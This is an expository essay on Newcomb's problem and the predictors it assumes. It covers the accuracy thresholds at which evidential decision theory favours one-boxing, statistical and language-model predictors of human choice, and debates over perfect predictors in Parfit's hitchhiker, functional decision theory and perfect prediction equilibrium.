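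The probabilities of a chaotic system's outcomes can still be predictable. Aaronson imagines a computer that gives a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year. Adding one butterfly to the initial conditions would hardly change that figure, because it already averages over a huge number of possible histories. He thinks brains may be different, because a tiny disturbance may determine whether a neuron close to its threshold fires, and this could change the probability of a major decision. Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably over time, so even the probabilities are hard to forecast.

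Freebits would limit prediction further. Aaronson suggests that someone under Knightian uncertainty might give a range, such as a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and refuse to be more precise. If an agent's choice depended on freebits, Omega might know only that she would take one box with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and examining her more closely would not narrow the range. If there are no freebits, a calibrated probability may be the most any predictor can give for an agent whose choice depends on quantum events. The predictor can be certain only when those events can't change what she does.

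## How accurate the predictor must be, and how accurate real prediction is

An Omega that can only give probabilities may still be accurate enough for Newcomb's problem, since with the usual payoffs EDT favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let K be the visible sum and M the hidden one. If R is the same for both choices, EDT recommends one-boxing when

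R × M > K + (1 − R) × M.

Adding R × M to both sides gives 2 × R × M > K + M. Dividing by 2M then gives

R > 1/2 + K/(2M).

The threshold depends only on how large the hidden sum is compared with the visible one:

| Hidden sum | EDT one-boxes if R is above |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times the visible sum | 0.5005 |
| 100 times | 0.505 |
| 10 times | 0.55 |
| 3 times | 0.667 |
| Equal to the visible sum | 1, so never |

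With the usual sums, one-boxing is ahead even when R is only 0.51, by $510,000 to $491,000.

A predictor may be better at recognising one kind of chooser than the other. If it is right about one-boxers with probability R₁ and about two-boxers with probability R₂, the same steps give R₁ + R₂ > 1 + K/M, so higher accuracy with one group can make up for lower accuracy with the other.

CDT has no threshold. It recommends two-boxing at every R, unless the predictor works by running a copy that the agent might be.

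Nozick expected people to disagree only when the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would take one box at 0.6. Several philosophers set the predictor's accuracy at 0.9 or 0.95 and still treat the problem as a real conflict. Wolpert and Benford argue that accuracy is irrelevant, because the two sides assume incompatible relations between the choice and the prediction. Neal replies that under one of those relations the prediction would be statistically independent of the choice, so the predictor would have no skill.

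### Why average accuracy is not enough

EDT has to use the accuracy that the agent herself expects, given everything she knows. Let B stand for all of that, including her upbringing, her headache and the arguments she has just thought of. Neal requires that

P(the prediction is right | she takes one box, and B) = P(the prediction is right | she takes both, and B) = R.

A predictor can have an excellent record and still fail this test. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show where an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and Cassandra asked her only about her subject. Her classmates scoff when the previous contestant takes one box and wins a million. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves saying it was a good thing she took both.

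The story makes fun of two-boxers, but Neal points out that the student is right. She knows what Cassandra asked and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the box is empty. Suppose 99 in 100 of these students take both and Cassandra predicts "both" for all of them. The prediction is then certain to be right if this student takes both boxes and wrong if she takes one. One-boxing gets her nothing and two-boxing gets her $1,000, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both.

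Neal tries to fix the story by supposing that she has only just started her degree and hasn't heard what her classmates think. She may then treat her choice as evidence of what philosophy students choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer, she may doubt that she is a typical philosophy student, and the 99% is again weak evidence about her own case.

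A commenter on *Is Omega Impossible?* gives a simpler case, in which Omega just asks people what they will do and believes them. This Omega will probably beat chance, since some people are honest. But anyone who knows the method should say "one box" and then take both boxes.

### Does the predictor know more than the agent?

Lê Nguyên Hoang's *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* turns this into a theorem. Omega estimates the probability that the agent will take one box, then fills that box with the same probability. The agent believes that Omega started from the same probabilities as she did and has at least all of her data. She doesn't know Omega's estimate.

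Let p be her own probability that she will take one box, and let σ² be the variance of Omega's estimate as she sees it, meaning how far she expects the estimate to stray from p. Hoang shows that the probability that the box is full is

- p + σ²/p if she takes one box, and
- p − σ²/(1 − p) if she takes both.

The difference between these is σ²/(p(1 − p)). One-boxing raises her expected winnings from the opaque box by M times this difference, and costs her K. She should therefore prefer one box, by EDT's way of comparing them, if and only if

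K/M ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the share of her uncertainty about her own choice that she expects Omega's extra knowledge to remove. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the two possible estimates in each row are equally likely:

| Omega's estimate | Share removed | Box full if she takes one | Box full if she takes both | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
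| Certainly 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | Both |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.0004 | 50.02% | 49.98% | Both |
| 0.48 or 0.52 | 0.0016 | 50.08% | 49.92% | One |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.64 | 82% | 18% | One |

For one-boxing to be the better choice with the usual sums, Omega needs to know only a tiny amount that the agent doesn't. If Omega has no such knowledge, the agent should take both boxes whatever the sums are. The philosophy student is in this situation, because Cassandra has no information about the student that the student lacks.

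The theorem doesn't apply if the agent is already certain what she will do, because the probability of a full box given the other choice is then undefined. It also assumes that Omega has all her data, which no ordinary predictor would. A psychologist may know statistics that she doesn't, but she knows what she is thinking. Hoang expects the same lesson to hold when each side knows something the other doesn't, but leaves this unproved. A predictor could still know more than she does without being supernatural. Hoang's example is a philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students and may now be very good at guessing what the next one will say.

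### Could anyone face a real Newcomb problem?

Several philosophers have thought that Newcomb's problem could not really arise. The strongest denial that Neal quotes is from J. L. Mackie, who wrote in 1977 that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies everything the problem seems to specify if the predictor is highly accurate. Ahmed called even a version with 90% accuracy science fiction. José Luis Bermúdez examined the real-life situations that others had proposed as Newcomb problems and rejected them all. He then challenged anyone who thinks the problem matters to describe a complete case and explain how a rational person in it could have the conditional probabilities the problem requires.

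Neal took up the challenge in 2026 with a predictor that uses nothing beyond present-day statistics. It would work like this:

1. The predictor chooses some traits that it can easily check, such as whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four such traits divide people into 16 categories.
2. It samples the population to find out how many people are in each category.
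3. It tells a sample of people that they are facing a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of accuracy R, and records what they take. Asking them what they would do isn't enough, because people often behave differently when the money is real. Since there is no such predictor yet, it has to fake the evidence, for example by bribing people to say that it predicted them correctly.
4. From these records it works out whether it could really achieve R. If it couldn't, it starts again with new people and a lower R.
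5. Once the accuracy it claims is one it can achieve, it runs the real version and predicts each participant from her category.

Step 4 is needed because people may choose differently when they hear a different R. The predictor looks for a figure that is still true after people have heard it, as a forecaster must when publishing a forecast that could affect the outcome. Neal admits that 0.5 might be the only such figure, but sees little reason to expect this.

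One of Neal's examples has two categories. Per 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Category A (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Category B (200 people) | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor says "both" for everyone in A and "one box" for everyone in B, it is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). Neal wants these two percentages to be equal. The predictor can make both about 77% by also predicting "one box" for a random 13.9% of category A, but this lowers its overall accuracy from 87% to 77%, and EDT doesn't require the percentages to be equal. The first method gives R₁ + R₂ = 1.63 and the second gives 1.54, both far above the required 1.001.

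The predictor could do better with more traits, but 20 yes-or-no traits already make over a million categories, too many to sample one by one. Neal suggests estimating each person's chance of one-boxing with a simple statistical model, then grouping people with similar chances.

### What would the participants believe?

The harder part of Bermúdez's challenge is what the participants can rationally believe. Neal calculates the accuracy they should expect in many versions of the scheme. If a participant doesn't know which category she is in, and has no other relevant information, she should expect an accuracy of exactly R. If she knows her category but has little idea how its members choose, she should usually expect an accuracy close to R. For instance, when R is 0.7 and her category contains a fifth of the population, she should expect about 0.63. If she has a trait that only a fifth of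 people share and the predictor ignores, the accuracy she should expect falls to 0.56 in one example.

Of these cases, the chance of a correct prediction differs most between the two choices for a participant who already has some idea of what people in her category do. She should expect the prediction to be right with probability 0.77 if she takes one box but only 0.29 if she takes both, which badly violates Neal's condition. But the two probabilities add up to 1.06, so EDT still favours one box, by about $55,000.

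Real participants know far more about themselves than these calculations allow for. A participant might think of a seemingly clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes, and doubt that anyone who knew only her category could have foreseen it. Neal suggests that the predictor keep its categories secret, or use narrow ones in which "unusual" people are common. He accepts that only a trial could show whether this would work, but thinks we can imagine such a case without fantastic elements, and that this is enough to make what to do in it a serious question.

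That seems a fair answer to Bermúdez and to Ahmed's charge of science fiction. It is a weaker answer to Mackie, who had a highly accurate predictor in mind, because Neal himself thinks near-perfect accuracy would take a detailed simulation. The scheme also depends on the participants not knowing what is predicted of them, as Hoang's theorem would suggest. A participant who knew her category and the prediction for its members would be in the same position as the philosophy student.

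Neal uses this to argue for two-boxing. If a participant learned exactly which influences connect her choice with the prediction, she would take both boxes, whatever those influences turned out to be. He concludes that she should take both even without learning them. Ahmed had already answered a similar argument by John Pollock. Her choice is evidence about what is in the box only until she learns the facts, so Ahmed treats the choices before and after as different problems that may have different answers. He says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT.

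### One prediction for everybody

Neal also describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one prediction for all participants. It finds out whether most people in some population would take one box. If so, it fills the opaque box for every participant; otherwise it leaves the opaque box empty for everyone. The participants know that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

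Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto and R is 0.8. A participant who has no idea whether most people take one box or both can imagine two equally likely Torontos with 100 people each, one with 80 one-boxers and the other with 20. Across both there are 100 one-boxers, and 80 of them live in the Toronto where the opaque box is full. If she sees herself as typical and takes one box, she should be 80% confident that it contains the million. By the same reasoning, if she takes both, she should be 80% confident that the opaque box is empty. As in the standard problem, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both.

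Neal points out that the one-boxers' usual taunt, asking two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so clever, fails here. If anyone's box is full then everyone's is, so in either Toronto the two-boxers go home with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. A one-boxer could correctly reply that people in a one-boxing Toronto are much richer than people in a two-boxing one, but one participant's choice doesn't decide which Toronto she lives in.

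This predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, so it can't tell individuals apart. A participant can still rationally expect it to be right about her with probability 0.8, because its prediction is based on what the majority does, which she doesn't know.

### How well can anyone predict people now?

The best-known experiment on Newcomb's problem used a fictitious predictor. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people, at the end of a session of Prisoner's Dilemma games, that a program from MIT had analysed their play and predicted their last choice. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 or nothing. They said that 92% of previous participants who took one box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. On those figures, taking one box yields an average of 230 points and taking both yields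 62.5. In the experiment, 65% of the participants took one box.

Neal reports that Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. The accuracy threshold with these sums is 54%. They chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on, so it would probably do worse with new people. The stakes were only about a dollar, and nobody thought for long.

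Brain scans have predicted much simpler choices better than chance. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked people to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it. The researchers predicted the button from brain activity up to ten seconds before people were aware of having decided, but they were right only about 60% of the time. In 2013 they reached similar accuracy, about four seconds ahead, for a choice between adding and subtracting.

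Sixty per cent accuracy would be more than enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing with the usual sums. But the people scanned had no reason to prefer either option, and the scan detected a choice that was already forming. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can think for as long as she likes after Omega has filled the box. Neal rejects a proposal to build a predictor from electrical signals that appear 350 to 400 milliseconds before people are aware of a decision, because people would have less than half a second to deliberate.

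Language models can now predict a much wider range of behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained the open model Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on a tenth of the participants, whom they had left out of the training. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person did. Centaur averaged 0.44, against 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. That is like giving the real choice a probability of 64% each time instead of 57%.

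This differs from being right 64% of the time, since a prediction counts as right even if the model gave the real choice a probability of only 51%. Centaur also saw what each person had done earlier in the same experiment, whereas a person plays Newcomb's problem only once. On logical reasoning problems, which Binz and colleagues left out of its training, Centaur scored 1.65, equivalent to a probability of about 19%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Centaur may have had more possible answers to choose from, but these problems are closer to Newcomb's problem in requiring careful reasoning.

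### Digital twins

Other researchers try to predict particular people. A "digital twin" is a language model that is given a long record of one person's answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from Twin-2K-500, a data set with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people, were right 71.7% of the time on average. This was 87.7% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again, so people repeated them only about 82% of the time. A predictor that works from old answers probably can't do much better than 82%, though Omega could examine the agent's brain as it is now.

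*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises results for twins built from interviews, also scored relative to how consistent people were with themselves two weeks later. The twins scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for a model given only people's demographic details. They scored 0.66 on economic games, which are more like Newcomb's problem.

Some of this success has little to do with the individual. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with full personal records scored 0.748 and twins with only demographic details scored 0.746, a difference that was not significant. Random answers scored 0.629, because the measure gives credit for near misses. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that models filling in personality questionnaires for particular people often stayed close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was the clearest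 exception, and only for some traits. In effect, many of these twins are category predictors like Neal's.

The models may be missing information that is in the records. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) taught a system which of a person's earlier answers matter for which new questions. When GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, received only the selected answers instead of the whole record, the share of answers it predicted exactly rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. Stronger models may do even better.

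### People who know about the predictor

People who answer a survey usually have no reason to care whether a model could have guessed their answers, but in Newcomb's problem an agent's choice depends largely on what she believes about the predictor. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* shows how much this can matter. In its first experiment, 84.8% of 99 people chose the equivalent of one box. The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine collects information about people before they arrive, and only 33.7% of 92 people made that choice, even though the machine had supposedly made two million predictions without a mistake.

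The added sentence may not explain the whole change. The second experiment also recruited people from a different website and asked more comprehension questions, and both experiments excluded over two-thirds of their participants. Even so, a predictor that learned from the first group to always predict one-boxing would have been correct for 85% of that group but only 34% of the second.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran a version with real money. One box held $1 and the other held $3 or nothing, depending on what an AI had supposedly predicted. Over 40% of people took one box, compared with 15% in the larger of two experiments when they believed the contents were random. With these payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing only if the predictor is more than 66.7% accurate, but people put the AI's accuracy at only about 62% on average. At that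 accuracy one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so under EDT the average participant should have taken both boxes. One-boxers and two-boxers also held similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy. A predictor that assumed people were following EDT or CDT would therefore have misjudged many of them.

The AI in these experiments made no real predictions. In one experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted one box for about half of them and both boxes for the rest. People in the second group gradually learned to take both boxes, which raised the AI's overall accuracy from 50.7% to 59.2% without any change in its predictions.

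## Perfect predictors as idealisations

Many arguments in decision theory rely on an Omega that never makes a mistake, although real forecasts of what people will choose are often wrong. If no such being can exist, those arguments may have no bearing on real choices. But they might still be informative as idealisations, since physicists learn a lot from frictionless planes, which don't exist either.

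### Does it matter if Omega is impossible?

*Is Omega Impossible?* summarises the sceptical view as "Omega is (nearly) impossible therefore problems presuming Omega are (nearly) useless". It raises a logical worry and a practical one. The logical worry is that Newcomb's problem may contain a contradiction. Anyone who adds 2 + 2 = 5 to the rest of arithmetic can prove that 1 = 0, and from there anything at all. If Newcomb's problem contains a less obvious contradiction, we can derive either answer from it, so neither answer is useful. The practical worry is that Omega's success may be faked. Magicians can make a signed card turn up inside a sealed envelope, so someone who has watched Omega succeed 100 times out of 100 should suspect a trick. It also warns that con artists could exploit an AI built to take Omega at face value.

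The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose work was the basis of EDT, decided late in life that Newcomb's problem was not a genuine decision problem. He compared it to Escher's drawing of a staircase that keeps climbing and ends where it began. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) argues that the flaw lies in the link between the agent's brain and the prediction. If the prediction depends on the brain state that constitutes the decision, the decision causes something in the past. If it depends on an earlier state, the agent might still change her mind, and the predictor would lack the power the problem gives it. Slezak concludes that anyone who supplies a plausible mechanism for the prediction has replaced the problem with a different one.

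This argument leaves out predictors that work out the later state from the earlier one, as Omega does when it copies a program and its closed environment. Slezak's predictor is also right only 95% of the time, so it can miss some changes of mind. A perfect Omega therefore isn't contradictory, at least for programs, even if physics rules one out for human beings.

Defenders of Omega can use it as an idealisation without claiming that it exists. A frictionless plane lets a student study gravity without accounting for friction. Similarly, a perfect Omega removes doubt about the predictor's accuracy, so we can ask whether an agent should act on a correlation between her choice and something she can't affect. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* goes further and argues that an agent faces Newcomb's problem as long as she believes someone has predicted her choice, whether or not anyone has.

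### Does the answer survive small errors?

Physicists can trust the frictionless plane because slippery planes behave almost the same way. On a slope at angle θ, a block accelerates at

g sin θ − μ g cos θ,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the friction. At 30 degrees the acceleration is 4.05 metres per second squared when μ is 0.1, 4.82 when μ is 0.01, and 4.90 when μ is zero. The smaller the friction, the closer the real plane comes to the ideal one.

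We can test Omega in the same way, by comparing what a theory recommends when R is exactly 1 with what it recommends as R approaches 1. If the two match, perfection is a harmless simplification. A commenter on *Is Omega Impossible?* defended Newcomb's problem this way, treating the perfect version as the limit of versions with a fallible Omega. The commenter argued that the best answer stays the same at every accuracy above the threshold, so it should be the same in the limit.

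EDT passes this test. With M for the hidden sum and K for the visible one, it values one-boxing above two-boxing by

(2R − 1) × M − K.

With the usual sums, this comes to $979,000 when R is 0.99, $998,800 when R is 0.9999, and $999,000 when R is 1. The formula is continuous, so EDT can become indifferent when R reaches 1, but its recommendation cannot reverse there. If the two boxes offer equal prizes, for example, EDT recommends taking both at every accuracy below 1 and is indifferent when Omega is perfect.

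### Causal decision theory and the infallible predictor

CDT also seems to pass. Unless the agent might be a simulated copy, it values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing at every R, so the limit is still $1,000. But some people think that a perfect predictor changes the problem, because two of the four outcomes can no longer happen:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
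|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Impossible |
| She takes both boxes | Impossible | $1,000 |

The usual argument for two-boxing compares the two outcomes in each column of the payoff table. If one outcome in each column is impossible, that comparison can't be made, and the agent seems to face a simple choice between a million dollars and a thousand. Philosophers have debated infallible predictors since at least the 1980s, in papers including Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988).

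If this argument were right, CDT would fail the test. Suppose Omega makes one mistake in a billion games. CDT recommends taking both boxes, but it would recommend taking only one if Omega never made a mistake. This switch is hard to justify, because the expected winnings from each choice, as calculated by EDT, differ by only a tenth of a cent between the two cases. The agent also couldn't tell which case she was in, because an Omega with that error rate has a 99.9% chance of playing a million games without a mistake.

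Two-boxers reply that an outcome that never happens could still have happened. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper made this point in 1978, in an early defence of CDT. If an agent takes one box and gets the million, Gibbard and Harper would deny that she would have got only a thousand by taking both. The million was already there, so she would have got $1,001,000 and the prediction would have been wrong. They held this even for an "infallible" predictor, by which they meant one that is in fact always right. A predictor can have a perfect record because nobody ever makes the choice that would have proved it wrong.

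This reply works if Omega is always right, but not if it is necessarily right, which is how Fischer defines infallibility. A necessarily right Omega predicts correctly in every possible situation, so if the agent had taken both boxes, the prediction would have been different and she would have got only $1,000. CDT could then recommend taking one box, but because of this extra assumption about what would have happened, not because R had reached 1. An Omega that runs a copy of a program isn't necessarily right, since a hardware fault could have made the copy and the original choose differently.

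The reply also doesn't depend on comparing columns. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give counterexamples to the dominance principle behind that comparison and reject it. They still recommend taking both boxes, based on a principle that links rational choice to maximising actual value.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that CDT's consistency prevents an agent from learning that her own choices are predictable. Suppose Omega runs its prediction program before the agent chooses, runs it again afterwards, and then looks at what she chose. She expects the two runs to agree with each other, but CDT doesn't let her treat either as tied to her choice. This remains true however often she sees all three match, although she could easily accept that someone else was predictable.

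The post cites a 2021 paper by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in which a CDT agent accepts a bet that loses money on average. Suppose a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy, and he is right 75% of the time. He can't have predicted that she would buy both, so she must think that at least one box has a 50% chance or better of holding $3. Under CDT, she should buy that box for an expected profit of at least 50 cents. But the box she buys is empty 75% of the time, so she loses an average of 25 cents. If the seller were perfect, she would lose the full dollar every time, so perfect prediction makes the loss larger but isn't needed to cause it.

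### What does a perfect driver predict?

Some decision problems ask about a situation that cannot arise if the predictor is perfect. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a driver who predicts perfectly never takes a non-payer to town. Leong explains in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* that if we ask what a non-payer would do in town with such a driver, we assume a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. We could prove that she pays and also that she refuses.

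A tiny chance of error removes the contradiction of a non-payer ending up in town. Leong imagines a driver who picks up every hitchhiker if a random number from 1 to 10,000 is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if the number is 120, we can easily imagine that it had been 1 and that the non-payer had ended up in town.

This makes it possible to apply the test. Suppose that staying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as Leong assumes, and that the fare is $100. A policy of refusing to pay then costs $999,900 on average, because it leads to a free ride only one time in 10,000, while a policy of paying costs $100 every time. As the driver's error rate falls to zero, the cost of refusing rises smoothly to $1,000,000, so the comparison between policies passes the test.

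EDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem carries over from nearly perfect predictors to perfect ones, but its verdict on whether to pay once in town in Parfit's hitchhiker does not. If the driver has any error rate above zero, an agent who has reached town knows that she is safe, and she should keep her $100 according to both EDT and CDT. If the driver is perfect, EDT gives no answer, because its verdict depends on how well she does if she is in town and refuses to pay, and that combination has a probability of zero.

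One solution is to pretend that the driver makes very rare mistakes. Leong objects that an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from one with a low error rate, so a perfect driver who predicts her response to a fallible one may be predicting the wrong thing. Another solution is to have the driver predict whether it would be logically coherent for her to be in town. But this makes it hard to say what she has committed herself to. A promise not to pay in an impossible situation seems empty, and all impossible situations are logically equivalent.

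Leong's own solution is to distinguish a situation from the input that represents it. It works like this:

1. List the situations in the problem (waiting in the desert, arriving in town, or remaining in the desert), leaving the agent's decision blank.
2. Match each situation with the observations someone in it would make, such as the desert followed by the town.
3. Give each set of observations a label. The label "town" is only a label, so it can't contain a contradiction.
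4. Treat the agent as a procedure that receives a label and returns an act.
5. To predict a non-payer, give her procedure the label "town", which describes a real situation for people who pay, and see what act it returns.

The procedure returns "refuse", so the driver leaves her in the desert. She never reaches town, so there is no fact about what she does there. But there is a fact about how she responds to that input, because any real agent does something when it receives an input, even if it only crashes. Her commitment to refuse now means something too, since it describes part of how she works.

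The solution requires care in specifying the input. Leong notes that if several sets of observations lead to the same situation, the driver has to say which one he means, because the hitchhiker may respond differently to each. She might also conclude that the driver isn't perfect, since she couldn't be in town if he were, and her response would then include that conclusion.

Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory (UDT) already uses a very similar idea. An agent who follows UDT compares whole policies and carries out the best one, rather than asking which act is best given what she has just observed. Paying in town costs her $100 and refusing costs her $1,000,000, so she adopts the policy of paying and follows it once she arrives. Leong pointed out that these policies include entries for observations that the agent could never consistently make. The same entries make the transparent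 version of Newcomb's problem well defined.

### A bomb that perfection defuses

Another example involves functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed from Yudkowsky's earlier theory. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside Omega. The philosopher William MacAskill offers a counterexample in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

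An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb if a long-dead predictor, which simulated her, predicted that she would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It wrote in a note that it had predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left, where she can see it. She is the last person alive, so her choice can't affect how anyone treats her later. According to CDT and EDT, she should take Right and pay the $100, whereas FDT implies that she should take Left and burn to death.

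FDT's recommendation makes sense if we judge policies. Someone who would take Left even after seeing the note almost never sees it, because the predictor almost always foresees what she will do and leaves the bomb out. Her policy saves $100 nearly every time and kills her once in 10^24 cases, so it is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $10^26. MacAskill judges the act instead. He thinks an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one, and that any acceptable theory must imply this.

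If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would take Left never finds the bomb there with a true note beside it, so MacAskill's example can't arise for her. At any error rate above zero, however small, it can arise, and following the policy is then fatal. Defending FDT only for perfect predictors therefore avoids his objection without answering it.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* defends the policy by comparing the bomb to ransomware. A criminal predicts whether a company would pay to recover its data, and attacks only companies that would. A company that would refuse is almost never attacked, but if the criminal wrongly predicts that it would pay, the company suffers a large loss it could have avoided for $100. The post concludes that critics judge the situation the agent is in while defenders judge her policy, and doubts that the word "rational" can settle which is correct.

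### Same accuracy, different methods

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. People often model an imperfect Omega as predicting perfectly most of the time and guessing at random otherwise. In *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, Leong says this is usually implausible, because a predictor won't succeed equally often against every way of making decisions.

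Suppose that 1,000 people play Newcomb's problem and Omega is right about 990 of them. If it predicts perfectly 98% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, its accuracy is 0.99 for every player, and EDT recommends that they all take one box. But Omega could also get the same score by always being right about 980 players who decide in familiar ways and guessing about the other 20, who use an unusual decision theory. Its accuracy for those 20 is only 0.5, and if they know this, EDT recommends that they take both boxes. As a commenter on *Is Omega Impossible?* observed, a few failures with unusual agents would hardly damage Omega's record.

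An agent can also exploit a predictor if she knows how it works. Another commenter considers an Omega that relies on what she has written online. If her posts imply that she will take one box, she can take both. The commenter suggests asking whether Omega's model resembles her closely enough to do whatever she decides, which a model consisting of her old posts would not do.

MacAskill makes a similar point about FDT. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and Omega predicts from nationality alone. Omega isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT treats the link between choice and prediction as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Yet many people adopt FDT because it is supposed to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He also argues that a series of tiny changes could turn a simple physical cause into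 a full predictor. FDT would have to switch its advice at some point in the series, and he finds it implausible that one tiny change could matter so much.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts the switch and gives a reason for it. The post's version of FDT follows CDT unless the agent can find a reliable link between her decision and the prediction, and can use that link to do better. Its advice therefore depends on the method:

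| How Omega predicts | What this version of FDT recommends |
|---|---|
| From the agent's nationality | Both boxes |
| From a gene with a 99.9% correlation with two-boxing | Both boxes |
| From a shrewd person's gut feeling | Usually both boxes |
| By simulating her | One box |
| By simulating her, when she can tell whether she is the simulation | One box if she is simulated, both if she is real |

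An Omega that used the gene and an Omega that used a slightly faulty simulation could be equally accurate and still call for different choices. EDT would treat them alike as long as the agent's evidence gave her the same R for each. This matters for the test because R can approach 1 in more than one way. This version of FDT keeps recommending two boxes as the gene becomes a better guide, but keeps recommending one box as the simulation becomes more faithful. Saying only that Omega is perfect leaves open which of these series the perfect case belongs to.

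Requiring Omega to be perfect rules out some methods of prediction. Omega can't rely on a rule that Scots take one box if even one Scot takes both. If Omega relies on simulation, an agent who takes one box when simulated and both when real will make it wrong every time, so a perfect Omega must never let her tell the difference. Most readers who hear that Omega is never wrong probably imagine something like a faithful simulation, and that assumption may do more than the accuracy itself to make one-boxing attractive.

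### Building a theory on perfect prediction

Some theorists take perfect prediction as an axiom. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) study games in which players move in turn, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Each player assumes that the others have correctly predicted her move and would have correctly predicted any other move. All the players know how the game will end.

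Their example of an assurance game has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. Peter moves first and can walk away, which leaves both players with 0. If he trusts Mary instead, she can cooperate, so that each gets 1, or cheat, so that she gets 2 and he gets −1. In the standard solution, Mary would cheat if she got the chance, so Peter walks away. Fourny and colleagues reason differently:

1. Suppose everyone knows that Mary will cheat. Peter would then walk away, and she would never get the chance. So nobody can know in advance that the game will end with Mary cheating, and the players can rule that outcome out.
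2. Peter now has to choose between 0 for walking away and 1 for trusting her, so he trusts her.
3. Mary has only one outcome left, so she cooperates.

Fourny and colleagues proved that repeating these steps always leaves exactly one outcome, and that no other outcome is better for both players. They also apply the method to a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pile of money or leave it for the other. The first player takes the money immediately in the standard solution, but with perfect prediction the players let it grow to the end.

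They discard Mary's option to cheat and make no assumptions about what players would do in situations the game never reaches, whereas Leong asks how Mary would respond if she received that input.

The conclusion that Mary can't cheat holds only if prediction is perfect. Suppose Peter predicts her policy with accuracy R and trusts her only if he expects her to cooperate. A policy of cooperating earns her R on average, while a policy of cheating earns her 2 × (1 − R), so cooperating is the better policy whenever R is above 2/3. But if R is below 1, it is still logically possible for her to cheat once Peter has trusted her, and doing so would earn her 2 instead of 1. She therefore needs a reason to stick to her policy, such as the one UDT provides.

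The axiom also excludes the agents that give Omega the most trouble. Suppose Peter announces "red" or "green", and Mary hears him and then lights a red or a green lamp. She prefers to prove him wrong:

| Peter announces | Mary lights | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 4 | 2 |
| Red | Green | 2 | 4 |
| Green | Green | 3 | 1 |
| Green | Red | 1 | 3 |

The rules of Fourny and colleagues exclude the last outcome because Peter would get at least 2 by announcing red. Announcing green would then certainly give him 3, so the players can rule out the second outcome, which gives him only 2. Announcing red would now certainly give him 4, so he announces red. Mary lights the red lamp and gets 2, although she is physically able to light the green one and would get 4 by doing so.

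A real counterpredictive agent would light the green lamp. The theory applies only to players who already believe that the others have predicted them correctly, so it doesn't show how Peter could predict her. Among such players the belief is self-fulfilling, as Fourny and colleagues describe it.

### Weak predictors in everyday life

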